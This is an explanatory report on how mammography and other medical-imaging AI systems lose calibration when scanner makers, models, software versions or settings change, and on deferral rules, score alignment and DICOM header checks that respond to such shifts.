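Mia ranked the exams very well, with an AUC of 0.95, but at the preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. It would have caught 438 of the 450 cancers, but also recalled 26,233 women in whom screening had found no cancer.

These results are compatible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose Mia gives an exam with cancer a score of 0.20 and a healthy exam a score of 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1117, it recalls only the woman with cancer. If images from a different machine triple both scores, to 0.60 and 0.15, the exam with cancer still ranks higher and the AUC is the same, but Mia now recalls both women.

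Mia most likely started poorly because Kheiron had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had calibrated the system on machines from several makers, including an older Hologic model, the Lorad Selenia. A list of accepted models would have deferred every Aberdeen exam from the first day, but a list of accepted manufacturers would have let them all through because it would have included Hologic.

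To correct the threshold, the researchers gave Kheiron a validation set of 16,204 screens, including screens from 200 women with confirmed cancer. The company returned a site-specific threshold of 0.2938, which greatly reduced recalls but also revealed a second problem.

### The jump in the monthly recall rate

With the new threshold in place, the researchers looked at each machine's monthly recall rate. On four of the five machines, it rose suddenly and stayed high, though the rises began on different dates. The researchers used the image headers to trace each rise to an update of Hologic's software. All five machines had started on version 1.7, and each of the four had moved to version 1.8 when its recall rate rose. The fifth, a mobile unit, stayed on version 1.7 throughout.

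| | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

The range of the human reader's monthly recall rates is slightly wider after the update, but the lowest and highest rates come from months with few women (7 recalls among 282 women and 13 among 164). The reader's accuracy hardly changed.

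The machines were updated on different dates, which makes this unusually good evidence for an observational study. If the season or a change in the women screened had caused the rise, the recall rate should have risen on all the machines at once. Nobody updated Mia during the period either, so the machine software is by far the most plausible cause.

It is less clear what the update did to the images. De Vries and colleagues report that it contained several enhancements that may affect image characteristics. A mammography machine first corrects the raw detector signal, then processes it for viewing by compressing the range of brightness, sharpening edges and reducing noise. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues explain in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* (2026) how this processing could mislead a classifier. Cysts usually have sharp edges and tumours fuzzy or spiky ones, and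 sharpening or blurring makes them look more alike. It can also make harmless areas resemble small calcifications. Something like this may have raised Mia's scores in Aberdeen, but nobody has shown that it did.

Kheiron then set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for exams from before the update and 0.4319 for exams from after it. The earlier threshold of 0.2938 lies between them and much closer to the first, as expected for a threshold fitted mostly to exams from the old software.

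The researchers tested the pair on 45,444 screens that Kheiron had not used for calibration.

| | Cancers found, of 303 | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, preset threshold | 298 (98.3%) | 21,929 (48.3%) |
| Mia, one threshold per software version | 277 (91.4%) | 5,896 (13.0%) |
| First human reader | 261 (86.1%) | 2,446 (5.4%) |

With the change, Mia detected 21 fewer cancers and made 16,033 fewer recalls. It would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers appeared only between screening rounds. Its recall rate of 13.0% is still above the British standard of under 9% for double reading with arbitration, and Kheiron recommends using Mia together with a human reader. Recall rates also still varied between machines, from 11.9% to 15.5%.

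Thresholds for AI systems other than Mia also depend on when the images were taken. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) deliberately calibrated three systems on badly chosen Swedish data. In one test, they set the threshold using healthy women from early years and cancers from late ones, then applied it to a representative population. The systems found 17% to 19% more cancers than they would have with a properly calibrated threshold, but produced 87% to 130% more false positives. They attribute this mainly to changes in machine models and software versions over the years. They could not separate the two, so Aberdeen is still the clearer evidence for the effect of software alone.

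### What a rule on the software version would have deferred

An input trigger could have caught the Aberdeen problem immediately. Mia could have used a list of the machine models and software versions on which somebody had checked its threshold, and deferred every other exam to a radiologist. Once the service had calibrated Mia for version 1.7, the first exam from an updated machine would have shown version 1.8 in its header, and the rule would have deferred it before any woman received a wrong recommendation. A rule that checked only the maker and model would have missed the update, because neither had changed.

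The rule would have deferred many exams, most of which Mia would have read correctly. Judging from the human reader's figures, about 10,250 of the 55,916 screens (18%) came from updated machines. At the first site-specific threshold, Mia would have recalled about 30% of these women, compared with about 11% under the old software. Of every ten deferred exams, Mia would therefore have cleared roughly seven, nearly always correctly. It would probably have recalled one of the other three under the old software too, and the update caused the remaining two recalls.

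Deferral adds no reading work if two radiologists already read every exam. But if the AI has replaced one of them, the clinic has to make up that radiologist's reading time from the day of the update until somebody sets a new threshold.

That can take a long time, because the usual way of setting a threshold requires confirmed cancers. Each Aberdeen machine performed about 310 exams a month, and screening found cancer in 0.8% of them, or two or three cancers per machine per month. Four machines would need about ten months to collect 100 cancers. The researchers had so few cancers from after the update that they had to give Kheiron 35 more before it could set a stable threshold.

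The rule also depends on a reliable header. Goldring and colleagues warn that hospitals do not fill in every field consistently and that manufacturers keep some information in private fields. Some suppliers also adjust the processing package's many settings to suit local radiologists' preferences. The images could then change while the version number stayed the same, and the rule would not trigger.

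It would fire often, though. In a sample of British screening data from 2016 to 2022, Goldring and colleagues found six versions of the Selenia Dimensions software alone, from 1.3 to 1.11. Some of those updates may have made no difference to an AI, and an update can even help. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied an ultrasound technique that measures the stiffness of a breast lump by how fast waves travel through it. They trained several models on 1,288 patients measured with the original software, then tested them on 385 patients measured with both the original and an updated version.

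The update raised the average speed in the first measurement from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second in the same patients. Two of the three models ranked the lumps better afterwards, with AUC rising from 0.902 to 0.941 and from 0.872 to 0.934, while the third model's AUC fell from 0.894 to 0.847. A version rule would have deferred all 385 patients for all three models. Deferral might have been unnecessary for the two that improved, although a better AUC does not prove that the old threshold still worked. It would have been right for the third, where no new threshold could have repaired the damage because the update had disturbed the ranking itself. These models used a few numbers, such as age and wave speed, rather than images, so the case is only partly comparable to Mia's.

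### Why a confidence trigger could have missed the false recalls

The Aberdeen study did not measure Mia's confidence in individual exams, so any account of what a confidence trigger would have done there is inference. The two thresholds suggest a difficulty. A score of 0.35 is 0.08 above the threshold for the old software and 0.08 below the threshold for the new one. A rule based on distance from the threshold would treat the exam as equally certain under both versions, even though the decisions are opposite.

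Some invented scores show what this can do. Suppose a system has an operating point of 0.27 and defers every exam that scores within 0.05 of it, from 0.22 to 0.32, to radiologists. Four healthy women have a mammogram. The second column gives the scores their images would receive under the old software, and the fourth gives the scores under the new software.

| Woman | Old score | Outcome | New score | Outcome |
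|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | cleared | 0.10 | cleared |
| B | 0.14 | cleared | 0.26 | deferred |
| C | 0.21 | cleared | 0.36 | recalled |
| D | 0.24 | deferred | 0.40 | recalled |

The update moved C's score from below the uncertain band to above it. The system used to clear her with a margin of 0.06 and now recalls her with a margin of 0.09, so by its own measure it has become more certain. It used to defer D to a radiologist and now recalls her without one. The trigger defers one woman in four both before and after the update, so the deferral rate doesn't reveal the change either.

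In a whole clinic, the deferral rate probably would change. It depends on how the scores are distributed, for example like this:

| Share of exams with this score or a lower one | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using linear interpolation between these points, the system originally clears 82% of exams, defers 9% and recalls 9%. After the update, it clears 54%, defers 21% and recalls 25%. The confidence trigger defers more exams and so prevents some false recalls, but the system still recalls a much larger share of women on its own, and almost all of the additional recalls are silent errors.

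A different confidence score, such as the entropy in the Dutch rule, might have done better. If these scores were probabilities, C's entropy would rise from 0.74 to 0.94, because her score rose from 0.21 to 0.36, which is closer to 0.5. A rule that deferred exams with an entropy above 0.80 would now send her to a radiologist. In the invented clinic, this rule would defer 37% of exams after the update instead of 11%, and confident recalls would hardly increase. The update would then add a lot of reading time but cause few false recalls. This works only because the update moved low scores towards 0.5.

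A one-sided trigger like Vara's gives similar protection against an upward shift in scores, because a healthy exam whose score drifts up goes to a radiologist. It does not protect against a downward shift, which would lead the AI to clear exams with cancer.

### Correcting the scores without knowing who has cancer

The Aberdeen researchers noticed the problem because the recall rate changed, which can be measured without any diagnoses. The AI's scores on a few hundred exams can also show a shift before anyone knows which women have cancer. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called unsupervised prediction alignment, which uses such shifts to correct the scores. The team came mainly from Kheiron and Imperial College London.

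The method starts with two sets of scores. The reference set comes from the scanner on which the developers chose the threshold, and the alignment set comes from the new scanner or the new software. For each set, the method works out the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of exams with a given score or a lower one. It then replaces each new score with the reference score that has the same share below it. In symbols, the corrected score is

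s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)),

where F_new(s) is the share of the alignment set that scores s or lower, and F_ref⁻¹ finds the score at that same point in the reference set. Between the points where it has data, the method draws straight lines.

The invented clinic's table is enough to convert new scores to the old scale. C's new score of 0.36 is a third of the way from 0.32 to 0.44. Those two scores correspond to 0.18 and 0.27 under the old software, and a third of the way between them is 0.21, so the system clears her again. D's score of 0.40 becomes 0.24, and she goes back to a radiologist. For an exam with an obvious cancer, a new score of 0.72 becomes 0.635, which is still far above the operating point.

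The correction is exact here because the invented update preserved the order of the exams. In practice, the two sets contain different women, and an update may raise some scores more than others. The method only ensures that the same share of exams is above the threshold as before. It does not reorder the scores from the new scanner, so it does not change the AUC and cannot help if the ranking has deteriorated, as it did in the third ultrasound model.

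Roschewitz and colleagues tested this with a standard neural network that they had trained for the purpose, not with Mia. They set its threshold on scanner A, a Hologic machine, at the point where sensitivity and specificity were equal, and then applied it to three scanners from other makers. They measured the result with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A perfect test scores 1 and a useless one 0. (In Aberdeen, Mia's index on the test screens was 0.50 at the preset threshold and 0.79 with the two version-specific ones.)

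| Scanner | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| B (IMS Giotto, Hungary) | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C (Siemens, UK) | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D (GE, UK) | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On scanner B, where the original threshold had been nearly useless, alignment more than doubled Youden's index. On C and D, the index barely moved, but alignment restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity there too. Youden's index does not measure this balance, which matters a great deal to a screening programme. A sensitivity of 0.70 with a specificity of 0.90 gives an index of 0.60, as does a sensitivity of 0.80 with a specificity of 0.80.

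The team also simulated a software update by sharpening the images from scanner A. The balance shifted suddenly, and alignment restored it within weeks. The recovery was not immediate because the simulation corrected each week's scores using exams from the previous two weeks. In the first week after an update, that window contains only old images, so the correction does not yet reflect the change. In the second week, half of the window is new.

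About 250 exams from the new scanner were enough for a good correction when the reference set had 3,221 exams. With 500 exams from the new scanner, a reference set of 1,000 gave stable results. Many screening sites collect 500 exams within days, according to the paper. But at about 310 exams a month, an Aberdeen machine would need more than three weeks to collect 250, and in that time Mia would have recommended about 50 extra recalls on that machine alone.

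The two approaches can work together here. The software version in the header can trigger deferral from the first exam after the update, and the clinic can end deferral once it has the 250 exams that the correction needs. This shortens the deferral period from many months to a few weeks. The header also shows which exams belong in the alignment set. If a set mixes images from before and after an update, the correction fits neither group. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each scanner.

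Moving the threshold, as Kheiron did in Aberdeen, would also restore the recall rate, but alignment keeps the old meaning of the scores, which matters for any later confidence trigger. On the scores from one new scanner, alignment reduced the expected calibration error from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 on the reference scanner. In the invented clinic, moving the operating point from 0.27 to 0.44 while keeping the uncertain band at 0.05 on either side would defer 7% of exams instead of the original 9%. The difference is small here but could be large with another score distribution.

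### When the disease has become more common

Alignment holds the share of positive exams constant, which is right only if the share of women with cancer is also constant. Suppose the reference clinic recalls 10% of women, and a hospital applies the correction in a diagnostic clinic where 20% of the women have cancer. Scores there are higher because more of the women have cancer, but alignment removes the increase, and the system again calls 10% of exams positive. Even if every one of those is a cancer, the system misses half of the cancers in the clinic.

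Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026) measured the effect in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*. Their model had to tell dividing cells from lookalikes in breast tumour slides from a scanner not used in training. They changed the proportion of dividing cells by leaving some cells out. The figures are F1 scores for a small network with no correction and with alignment.

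| Dividing cells among the candidates | No correction | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Natural proportion (about 40%) | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| 20% | 0.609 | 0.566 |
| 60% | 0.784 | 0.771 |

Alignment helped at the natural proportion, which was close to that of the training scanners, but at the other two proportions it did worse than leaving the scores unchanged.

Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by using a second model. They run a much larger network, which works better on unfamiliar scanners, on the same unlabelled images, and then shift all the small network's scores by one constant until its average probability matches the larger network's. Because the reference comes from the new images, it can follow a real change in prevalence. This gave F1 scores of 0.762, 0.646 and 0.832, each better than with no correction. With five unlabelled images, the correction worked nearly as well as a threshold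 chosen using labels from the new scanner. The method requires a larger model that is reliable on the new scanner. One of the four that the team tried had a poor threshold of its own, and matching the small network to it reproduced the fault and gave almost no improvement.

Roschewitz and colleagues state that they assume constant prevalence. They think this is reasonable in screening, where programmes know roughly how much cancer to expect and similar populations have similar rates. If the new prevalence is known, a hospital can resample the reference set to match it. If nobody knows why the scores have moved, they advise against automatic correction without further investigation. They also suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, to look for other causes. Regulators would also have to agree in advance to a medical device that adjusts itself.

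### One exam or a month of exams

A single exam is enough to identify the software version, but detecting a shift in the scores requires looking at their distribution across many exams. A score of 0.36 could belong to a slightly suspicious image from the old software or a healthy image from the new. A deferral rule that judges exams one at a time therefore cannot detect the shift.

An Aberdeen machine performed 50 exams in three or four working days, which is enough to detect a large shift in the AI's recall rate. If the AI usually recalls 11% of a machine's exams, it should recall five or six out of 50. At 30%, it would recall about 15, and a count that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times if the rate were still 11%. Detecting a rise from 11% to 13% with similar confidence takes about 2,200 exams, or seven months on one machine, and by then the machine may have received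 another update.

A clinic can also miss the change if it pools exams from all its machines. If the recall rate on one machine out of five rises from 11% to 30%, the rate for the whole service rises only to about 15%, not far above the 13.2% that Mia reached in an ordinary month. The Aberdeen researchers saw a clear jump because they plotted each machine separately.

Another weakness of bulk monitoring is that a rise in recalls looks much the same whether the images have changed or more of the women have cancer. Telling the two apart takes other evidence, some of which can come from the image header. If recalls jump on the day of a software update, on one machine but not on its neighbours, the patients are unlikely to be the cause.

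None of this helps women screened before the clinic notices the problem. The surest protection is not to change the machines at all. When the Aberdeen service later tried Mia in live screening, it paused all hardware and software changes for the length of the study (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*).

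## Differences between scanner makers and between models of one maker

A screening service can keep its machines unchanged during a study, but an AI product sold across a country has to handle images from many makers, models and software versions from the start. A provenance rule must specify which of these differences matter. A rule that checks only the maker may pass images that the AI misreads. If the rule checks every setting, few exams will match, and radiologists will have to read nearly all of them. The Aberdeen update showed that checking both maker and model can still be insufficient. A larger British study found problems between two models from the same maker.

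### Two Hologic models

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on stored exams from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. Its performance was much the same on Hologic, GE and Siemens machines but differed between Hologic models. The AI recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions.

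A rule that checked only the maker would have accepted both groups. Averaging by maker would also have hidden the problem, because 77,840 exams came from the older model and only 4,692 from the newer one. Hologic's combined recall rate is about 6.6%, which looks unremarkable.

A rule that deferred every exam from the newer model would have deferred 4,692 exams. If the women scanned on the two models were alike, the AI would have cleared about 89 of every 100 deferred exams, recalled about six on either machine, and recalled about five only because they were taken on the newer one. The same kind of rule would have avoided more extra recalls per deferred exam in Aberdeen, where about 20 of every 100 deferred exams were extra recalls. Kelly and colleagues also set a separate operating point for each service, so part of the gap between the models may reflect which services had the newer machines.

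They then ran the AI on new exams at two London services between November 2023 and February 2024, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had chosen the first operating point using exams from around 2016. After about two weeks, they saw that the AI was recalling far too many women and changed the operating point.

| | AI recall, first operating point | First reader, same period | AI recall, new operating point | First reader, same period |
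|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as on the stored exams. As in Aberdeen, the AI still ranked cases well, but its operating point was wrong. The team had aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The new operating point achieved this at the first service, but at the second the AI's recall rate was still more than five points above the first reader's.

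The Selenia Dimensions is only part of the explanation that Kelly and colleagues give. They describe a general shift between 2016 and 2023 that affected the human readers as well as the AI, and that included the new machines, readers who had become less inclined to recall, and a different mix of cases. At one point they do attribute a doubling of the recall rate to the change in machine type, and the closeness of 11% to 12% to the 10.9% from the stored exams also suggests that the machine played a role.

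Radiologists' habits do not affect the AI's score, so they can widen the gap between the AI and the reader but cannot raise the AI's own recall rate. Cancer was more common in the second period, which would have raised recalls after the correction, but recalls fell. The remaining possible causes are the scanners and any other changes in the images or the women in those years. The scanner is a likely cause, but nobody has shown that it was the only one.

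### When the maker changes

The gap between makers was much larger in eastern Switzerland. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, which scores each exam from 0 to 100, on 22,673 stored exams from six screening sites. They looked for the threshold with the highest Youden's index, first for all exams together, where it was 23, and then for each device.

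| | Siemens Inspiration | Philips L50 | GE Pristina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Median score, all exams | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 28 | 74 |
| Best threshold for the device | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Cancers missed at the common threshold of 23 | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 |
| Cancers missed at the device's own threshold | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 |

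These figures allow a rare direct comparison of the two kinds of trigger on the same errors. Lowering the Philips threshold from 23 to 16 finds four of the twelve missed cancers and flags about 200 more exams, so a confidence trigger that deferred Philips exams with scores from 16 to 22 would have sent about 200 exams to radiologists and caught those four cancers. The other eight would have remained silent errors because they scored below 16, where a rule based on the margin would treat the AI as more certain. An input trigger that deferred every Philips exam would have caught all twelve but required 5,764 deferrals. The confidence trigger would have required about a tenth as many deferrals per cancer caught.

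Blum and colleagues had only 33 cancers and chose and tested the thresholds on the same exams, so the exact numbers could easily differ elsewhere. But they judged the AI's performance on the Philips device poor even at that device's own threshold, and they raised the possibility of not using the AI on some devices at all.

A list of accepted makers would not have prevented this, because NICE's list for ProFound AI includes Philips for the kind of mammogram in the Swiss study. An executive at iCAD, which makes ProFound AI, told the researchers that the software was trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. A scanner maker's inclusion on a vendor's list may mean only that the software can process its images. A hospital that wants to use the list for deferral needs to know whether anyone has checked the operating point.

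Each AI product also needs its own list. In the Swedish tests by Schurz and colleagues, three AI systems performed better on Philips images than on GE images, whereas ProFound did worst on Philips. When the researchers set the threshold on Philips exams and applied it to GE exams, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers than with the right threshold. When they applied a GE threshold to Philips exams, the systems found 11% to 33% more cancers, but false positives rose by 63% to 442%. Performance also differed between two regions that both used GE machines. Schurz and colleagues suspect differences in scanner models and software versions, in which case checking only the maker's name would again be too coarse.

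All of these products were presumably trained on images from several makers' scanners. Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, tested networks trained on images from only one maker. They trained the networks to identify the quarter of women with the densest breasts, a simpler task than finding cancer, and gave each network images from 2,169 women.

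The network trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images. The one trained on GE images had an AUC of 0.97 on GE images and between 0.63 and 0.68 on images from the other two makers. Chance differences in training cannot explain these drops, because five more networks that the team trained on separate groups of Hologic exams all had AUCs between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images. A network trained on an even mixture of the three makers' images did best overall, though it was weaker on GE images than on Siemens images.

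An AUC of 0.56 is close to chance, and changing the threshold cannot improve it. Google's system needed a new operating point for the newer Hologic model, and deferral could end once that was set. The Hologic-trained network would need retraining before use on GE images, and until then a rule would have to defer all of those images.

Hickman and colleagues do not know whether the detectors or the image processing caused the collapse. Hologic and Siemens machines both use selenium detectors with 70-micrometre pixels, while GE machines use caesium iodide detectors with 100-micrometre pixels. If the detectors caused it, the maker's name is only a proxy for the detector type, and a rule could group Hologic with Siemens more safely than either with GE.

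### Exposure, dose and processing

Two exams from one machine can also differ because of how the radiographer or the service set it up. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (*Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) covered 28,278 exams, 324 of them followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year. The study related the accuracy of radiologists and of the best AI models from an open competition to seven parameters: machine version, tube voltage, two measures of X-ray exposure, paddle size, compression force and breast thickness. These parameters affected sensitivity by up to 10% and specificity by up to 5%.

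Some effects differed between radiologists and AI. When exposure rose by one standard deviation, the specificity of the combined AI models fell by 4.5%, but the radiologists' specificity did not change detectably. Stronger compression lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3% per standard deviation and had no detectable effect on the AI. A radiologist's judgment that an image is good is therefore a poor check on whether the AI can read it.

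Exposure is continuous, so a rule based on it has to set a range. If exposure follows a bell curve and specificity falls linearly as exposure rises, a rule that deferred exams more than two standard deviations above the average would defer about 2.3% of them. Specificity in that group would be at least 9 points lower than at average exposure, so the rule would prevent a false positive caused by the exposure for about one in ten of the healthy women it deferred. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that a rule based on exposure could be about as efficient as a rule based on scanner model was for Google's system.

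Settings vary a great deal between hospitals. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected image headers from 498 British mammography machines, most of those in the national screening programme. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the standard dose, and only about a third used the standard dose itself. Two Siemens Inspirations had the same software version, VB41A, but processed images differently, and their pictures of a test object differed visibly in contrast. One used a setting named after its screening unit. A rule that checked only maker, model and software version would have treated the two machines as identical.

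### A liver model on a scanner it had not seen

The same questions arise in liver MRI. In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) examined AI models that grade liver scarring, using 460 exams from three scanners, a Philips and two Siemens models. They compared a pooled test, in which the training data include some exams from every scanner, with a held-out test, in which the AI model trains on exams from two scanners and is tested on exams from the third.

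Their main measure was a concordance index, the share of patient pairs in which the model scores the sicker patient higher. The two patients in each pair were imaged on the same scanner and have livers at different stages of disease. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| | Scanner also in the training data | Scanner held out |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.750 | 0.646 |
| Classifier using measured shape and texture | 0.723 | 0.561 |

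The two models were statistically indistinguishable when every scanner was in the training data, but the second was clearly worse on unseen scanners. The neural network did worst on the Philips scanner, at 0.578, compared with about 0.68 on each Siemens scanner. The training data included another Siemens scanner for each Siemens tested but no other Philips, which fits the idea that the maker matters. Three scanners are far too few to establish this, and the researchers had used one of the Siemens scanners to guide earlier development.

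Thresholds transferred even less well than rankings. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the network's accuracy for cirrhosis, the most severe stage, was no better on any scanner than labelling every patient as cirrhosis-free. On the larger Siemens group, accuracy was 0.391, and a threshold fitted to that scanner's patients raised it to 0.739.

The audit also found a software bug. For one of the Siemens scanners, the classifier's AUC for cirrhosis was 0.726 in the pooled test but 0.171 when the scanner was held out. An AUC that low means the model usually ranked patients without cirrhosis above those with it. The cause was a program meant to crop each scan to the liver. In 115 of the 460 exams, it placed the crop box outside the liver, and the features measured there were all zero.

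Of the 93 affected patients on the two other scanners, 74 had cirrhosis, so the classifier could learn that zeros meant cirrhosis. None of the 22 affected patients on the held-out scanner had it. In the pooled test, the classifier was trained on some of those 22 and could learn the exception. After the researchers fixed the bug, the AUC was 0.568 in the pooled test and 0.519 with the scanner held out, both close to guessing.

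No provenance rule would have deferred these exams, because their headers were in order and they came from the expected scanners. A check for an empty box would have caught all 115. The case also matters for deciding which scanners to put on an allowed list, because someone relying on the pooled figure of 0.726 would have admitted a scanner on which the repaired classifier was nearly useless. Pritha and colleagues later injected errors of this sort in 24 ways. The concordance index changed by at most 0.013 in the pooled test but fell by as much as 0.090 on held-out scanners.

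### Writing an allowed list

The DICOM header has fields for most of what a rule might check, but many can be empty. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2024c* (2024), the part of the standard that defines the contents of image files, requires the general equipment section to include a field for the maker but allows that field to be blank. Model name, serial number and software version are optional. A stricter section in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2022a* (2022) makes all four mandatory for the kinds of image that use it.

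| Field | What a rule could require | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Hologic | May be blank |
| Model | Selenia Dimensions | Optional; machines of this model have two kinds of anti-scatter grid |
| Software version | 1.7 | Optional; may list several components |
| Processing setting | A setting already tested | Each maker stores it in a different place |
| View | The standard views of each breast | Can be missing or wrong |
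| Exposure | Within the tested range | Each site can change its default |

Each entry on the list is a combination of such values and can have its own operating threshold. The final arrangement in Aberdeen amounts to a list with two entries, one for each software version. The program reads the required fields and defers the exam if any is blank or if the combination is not on the list. Otherwise it applies the threshold stored with the entry.

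NEMA's *DICOM PS3.3 2026a* (2026) already has a structure for recording which makers, groups of models and versions a scanning protocol suits. It was not designed for AI, but an AI supplier could use the same form to publish a list of the scanners its product suits.

Hologic's version 1.11 is newer than 1.7, but a program that reads version numbers as decimals will treat 1.11 as the older one. Even if the program orders versions correctly, an entry such as "1.7 or later" is unsafe because it admits every future update untested. Published reports also disagree about the version behind the Aberdeen jump, which De Vries and colleagues gave as 1.8 and Mackenzie and colleagues give as 1.10.0.412.

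Their audit also shows how quickly a list grows as the rule becomes more detailed.

| The rule checks | Entries needed for the audited machines |
|---|---|
| Maker | 4 |
| Maker and model | 7 |
| Maker, model and software version | 36 |
| The same plus processing setting | At most 185 |

The last figure assumes that every version of a model occurs with every processing setting, which is unlikely. Even 36 entries are a lot of work if each needs its own threshold based on confirmed cancers. At the 0.8% detection rate of screening in Aberdeen, collecting 100 cancers for each entry would take 450,000 exams in total, and some entries would never reach 100. The audit included seven Fujifilm machines, which ran seven different software versions.

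A more practical approach is to use the AI's own output to decide where to split an entry. At the rates for Google's system, 300 exams (about a month's work for one Aberdeen machine) would produce about 19 recalls on the older Hologic model and about 33 on the newer one, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. If the AI's recall rate and scores on a new scanner version match those on the old one, and the women are similar, the clinic can list the two together. It can't simply compare two hospitals this way, because their patients may differ too.

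### Updates that change nothing

Any rule on software versions will sometimes defer exams unnecessarily. Mackenzie and colleagues list changes from Hologic's release notes for several updates, and one of the changes in version 1.11.0.386 was to the brightness of breast implants. Google's system does not accept women with implants. If the implant change had been the only one, a version rule would have deferred every exam on the updated machines because of a change to images that the AI never reads.

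Release notes are not always complete, so the clinic cannot safely rely on them to make an exception. It could take images of a test object before and after the update, as the audit did with one Fujifilm machine, whose images had visibly more contrast after a change of software and settings. A visible difference is a good reason to keep deferring, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that the clinic can stop, because processing may affect breast tissue differently from plastic and the AI may respond to changes too small to see.

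Such interruptions need not be constant. In records from one British physics department, one Hologic software version stayed in use for ten years, although others lasted only a year or two. The department's machines ran two to six versions at any one time.

### Blank and wrong entries

Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, checked the Series Description, a text field in the image header that often gives the direction of the X-ray beam. It gave the direction in only 12,580 of 22,274 radiographs (56.5%), and in 364 of those it would have led a program to label a side view as frontal. A rule that accepted only images labelled as frontal would have deferred the more than 9,600 radiographs with no direction given and accepted the 364 mislabelled side views.

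The body part entry is not much more reliable. In *Standardizing DICOM annotation*, Cheng, Fabel and colleagues (2025) examined 20,876 radiographs from a German university hospital. The entry was missing in 13%, and the rest used 116 different non-standard terms, which a radiologist reduced to 36. A system that required an exact match with a short list of terms would have deferred many sound images because their labels used other words. Software can standardize such labels, but it makes mistakes. In *Evaluation of standardized DICOM labels assigned by a hybrid AI tool* (2026), one such tool gave the right body part for 36 of 41 head CT studies.

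Comparing the header with the image works better than relying on either alone. Cheng and colleagues searched the headers for breast images and got 169 results, some of them wrong. When they kept only the images that a classifier also recognized as breasts, they had 165, all correct, and lost just over 1% of the true breast images.

These error rates are for fields that often depend on staff or local set-up. The scanner normally writes its own maker, model and software version, so those fields are probably more accurate, but none of these studies measured their accuracy, even though a provenance rule depends on them most. Mackenzie and colleagues report only that some fields in their audit were incomplete and that, in their experience, even complete fields can contain errors.

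Hospitals can also delete data about the equipment when they remove patients' identities from image files. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning* (2017), a white paper from a meeting on medical imaging, warned that this step sometimes removes technical data that later processing needs. In the London test of Google's system, a local computer replaced patients' identities before it sent the images to the cloud. A hospital with such an arrangement should check the equipment fields before the identities are replaced, or make sure that the replacement keeps those fields.

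### Altered images with a plausible header

An allowed list fails completely if the header describes an acceptable image but the pixels don't match it. Anyone who can edit the file can write an accepted maker and version into the header, or alter the image and leave the header alone. A mismatch can also happen by accident, because a program that compresses or resizes images on their way to the AI can change the pixels while the header still describes the scanner correctly.

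DICOM has had a partial remedy since 2001, when the standard gained its first digital signature profiles, according to *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (2020). The sender uses a secret key to compute a code from all or part of the file, and stores the code in the header with a certificate that identifies the signer. Any system that receives the image can check whether the signed part has changed. Signatures last only a few years, because certificates expire and faster computers weaken old encryption methods.

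Checking image signatures is harder across hospitals. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* (2007) attributed the slow uptake of signatures to the lack of a widely used system for issuing and checking certificates. It is unclear how many hospitals sign their images today. *Secure near-lossless medical image compression and encryption with image-specific post-quantum key management* (2026) still lists manipulation among the risks to DICOM images and proposes a new verification scheme, so the older mechanism has evidently not solved the problem. A rule that required a signature would defer every exam from a hospital whose scanners do not sign their images.

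A signature also cannot show that the header was correct when the file was signed. If a radiographer selects the wrong view and the scanner signs the file, the signature will be valid even though the header is wrong. If the signature covers only the pixels, the equipment fields can still be edited.

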